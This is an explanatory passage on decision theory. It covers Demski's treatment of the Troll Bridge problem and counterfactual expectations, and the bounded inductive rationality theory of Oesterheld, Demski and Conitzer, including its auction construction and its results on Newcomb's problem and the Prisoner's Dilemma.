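Demski does not conclude that agents should simply use conditional expectations, since those that do refuse to cross the Troll Bridge. The Dutch book argument requires only that counterfactual and conditional expectations be equal, not that the agent calculate one from the other.

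Suppose an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Because the two agree, the bookmaker cannot profit. Now suppose, as the Löbian argument does, that the agent has proved X. Its conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation need not change. If the counterfactual expectation stays at 10, the agent can still cross, and the bridge holds. So X does not follow from the supposition that X is provable, and Löb's theorem yields no proof of X. Without that proof, the conditional expectation stays at 10, and the two expectations still agree.

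A troll could blow up the bridge whenever the agent's two expectations differ. Demski thinks this would just punish anyone who departs from evidential decision theory. Followers of that theory don't cross, so nobody could cross safely, and refusing would no longer seem foolish.

In the example, the two expectations agree because Demski chose them to. A complete theory, which Demski calls restrictive, would need constraints that make them converge as the agent learns, at least when it gets good feedback. The constraints must still let the expectations differ under a supposition like the one above. In particular, a proof that an action has a bad result must not automatically lower the action's counterfactual expectation. Demski had not constructed such a theory in 2021, but suggested two places to look for one.

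One approach is to add axioms to the permissive theory until an agent using it takes one box in Newcomb's problem and can still cross the bridge. The other is to base decisions on bets that are canceled and refunded if their condition turns out false. Ordinary conditional probability also behaves like a refunded bet, but if the agent proves that B implies A, the probability of A given B becomes 1. The new bets would have to be priced independently of such proofs, so that "crossing leads to an explosion" could keep a low price even after it was proved, as long as no crossing ever ended in an explosion. Demski describes this as a radical departure from the usual definition of conditional probability.

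The proposal for refunded bets would probably bring back the chicken rule. If the agent is certain not to take an action, it refunds every bet on that action, so the bets don't indicate the action's value. Demski thinks the rule might do no harm on the bridge in this case. An agent that crosses may have done so because the bets favoured crossing rather than because of the rule.

Even a finished theory of this kind would not solve XOR Blackmail or the transparent-box variant of Newcomb's problem, where an agent must judge a whole policy, not just one action. Demski suspected that a permissive agent expecting to face Newcomb's problem would want to rewrite itself, and hoped to show that a restrictive agent would not.

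### Testing promises instead of valuing untaken actions

In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski found it plausible that some learning algorithms already handle the Troll Bridge by discarding hypotheses that do badly, though we might not learn the correct reasoning from them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of learning that uses no counterfactual expectations. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round, it picks one option and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The rewards of the other options are undefined, not just unknown.

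In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent chooses between a safe option that pays 1/2 and a risky option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew what each option was worth, it would know which one it was going to choose, and it would then prefer the other. So no deterministic agent can know all the logical facts and always choose the option that those facts imply is better. But the agent can observe that the risky option pays 0 whenever it takes that option.

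A hypothesis in this theory is a procedure that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. The agent also estimates its own reward in each round. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent boundedly rational if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It must have followed the hypothesis's recommendations in some set of test rounds, and the total by which rewards fell short of promises in those rounds must grow without limit.

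Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between the two bills, with a reward of 0.5 for the 5 and 1 for the 10, and that it always takes the 5 and estimates 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises 1 always promises more than the agent's estimate, so the agent must test it. Every test yields the promised reward, so the agent never has a reason to reject the hypothesis. To meet the second condition, it must therefore raise its estimate to 1 in all but finitely many rounds. The first condition then requires its average reward to approach 1, so it takes the 10 in almost every round. The agent never has to refute the claim that the 10 is worthless, because a low promise for the 10 does not override a higher one.

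### The auction and its tests

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises or its account balance, whichever is lower. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and that bidder pays its bid and receives the resulting reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance that shrinks over time but has an infinite sum. For example, hypothesis i can receive 1/(n × i²) in round n.

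In the two-bill problem, suppose hypothesis 1 recommends taking the 5 and promises a reward of 0.5, while hypothesis 2 recommends taking the 10 and promises 1. All accounts start at zero. If hypothesis 1 wins the opening tie, it earns enough to bid 0.5 from then on. Hypothesis 2 collects allowances of 0.25, 0.125, 0.083 and 0.063 in the first four rounds. In round 5 it bids the total, 0.52, and wins, so the agent takes the 10. The reward of 1 gives hypothesis 2 enough to bid its full promise in every later round.

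If we add a hypothesis 3 that recommends the 5 and falsely promises 1, it needs 4,550 rounds of allowances before it can bid 1. If it then wins the tie with hypothesis 2, it pays 1, earns 0.5 and is left with about 0.5, so it can't bid 1 again until about round 410,000. The agent never stops testing the false promise, but the tests become so rare that it loses nothing on average.

The agent therefore doesn't need random exploration or a minimum probability for each action, but it must test promises repeatedly, which is a kind of exploration. If one option were a button that destroys the world, some hypothesis would promise a reward of 1 for pressing it, and the agent would have to test that promise unless its own estimates were at the maximum in all but finitely many rounds. Under the theory, only the reward in the current round counts, so the agent has no reason to protect later rewards.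 Demski's objection to forced exploration also applies here.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can easily identify an option that pays at least a certain amount whenever it is taken, the agent's long-run average reward will be at least that amount. In Newcomb's problem with an accurate predictor, taking one box reliably pays the large prize, so the agent learns to take one box. Unlike the permissive agent, it does not get stuck, because it never has to work out what taking both boxes would have paid on a round when it took one.

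The same theorem covers a repeated Troll Bridge in which the bridge explodes only if PA is inconsistent. Let the reward be 0 for an explosion, 0.5 for staying and 1 for a safe crossing. PA is consistent, so crossing always gives a reward of 1, and the agent learns to cross in almost every round without having to prove that the bridge is safe. A hypothesis based on the Löbian argument may recommend staying, but the agent can still test one that recommends crossing.

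### What the agent gives up

Many theories of learning evaluate an agent by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what another option would have paid. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a version of Newcomb's problem in which minimising regret is a bad goal. If the agent takes one box with probability p, that box is worth 1/4 + p/2, and taking both is worth p/4 more. An agent that always takes one box earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while an agent that always takes both earns 0.25 with no regret. Always taking both minimises regret by making the rejected option worth less, but it also earns the agent as little as possible.

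The theory also limits what the agent's hypotheses can compute about it. Suppose a hypothesis could always compute the agent's choice and estimate in advance. Whenever the estimate was below 1, it could recommend an option the agent was not going to take and promise 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis without ever testing it, which breaks the second condition. So the agent must use more computing power than its hypotheses, though the auction needs only slightly more. The chicken rule has a similar effect, because it prevents PA from proving which action the agent will take.

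The theorem shows that some pairs of these agents learn to cooperate when they play a Prisoner's Dilemma against each other repeatedly, even though each agent cares only about the current round. In the proof, the players coordinate their tests, so that whenever one tries defecting, the other defects too. The theorem also allows many other outcomes, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee for itself by a fixed move. So Ann and Bob could cooperate, but the theory doesn't predict that they will.

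All these guarantees concern averages over an endless series of rounds, and the agent may choose badly in any finite number of them. If it faces the two bills only once, it may take the $5 bill without violating either condition. The reward for taking the $10 bill is undefined in that round, so the theory gives no sense in which the agent has lost $5.
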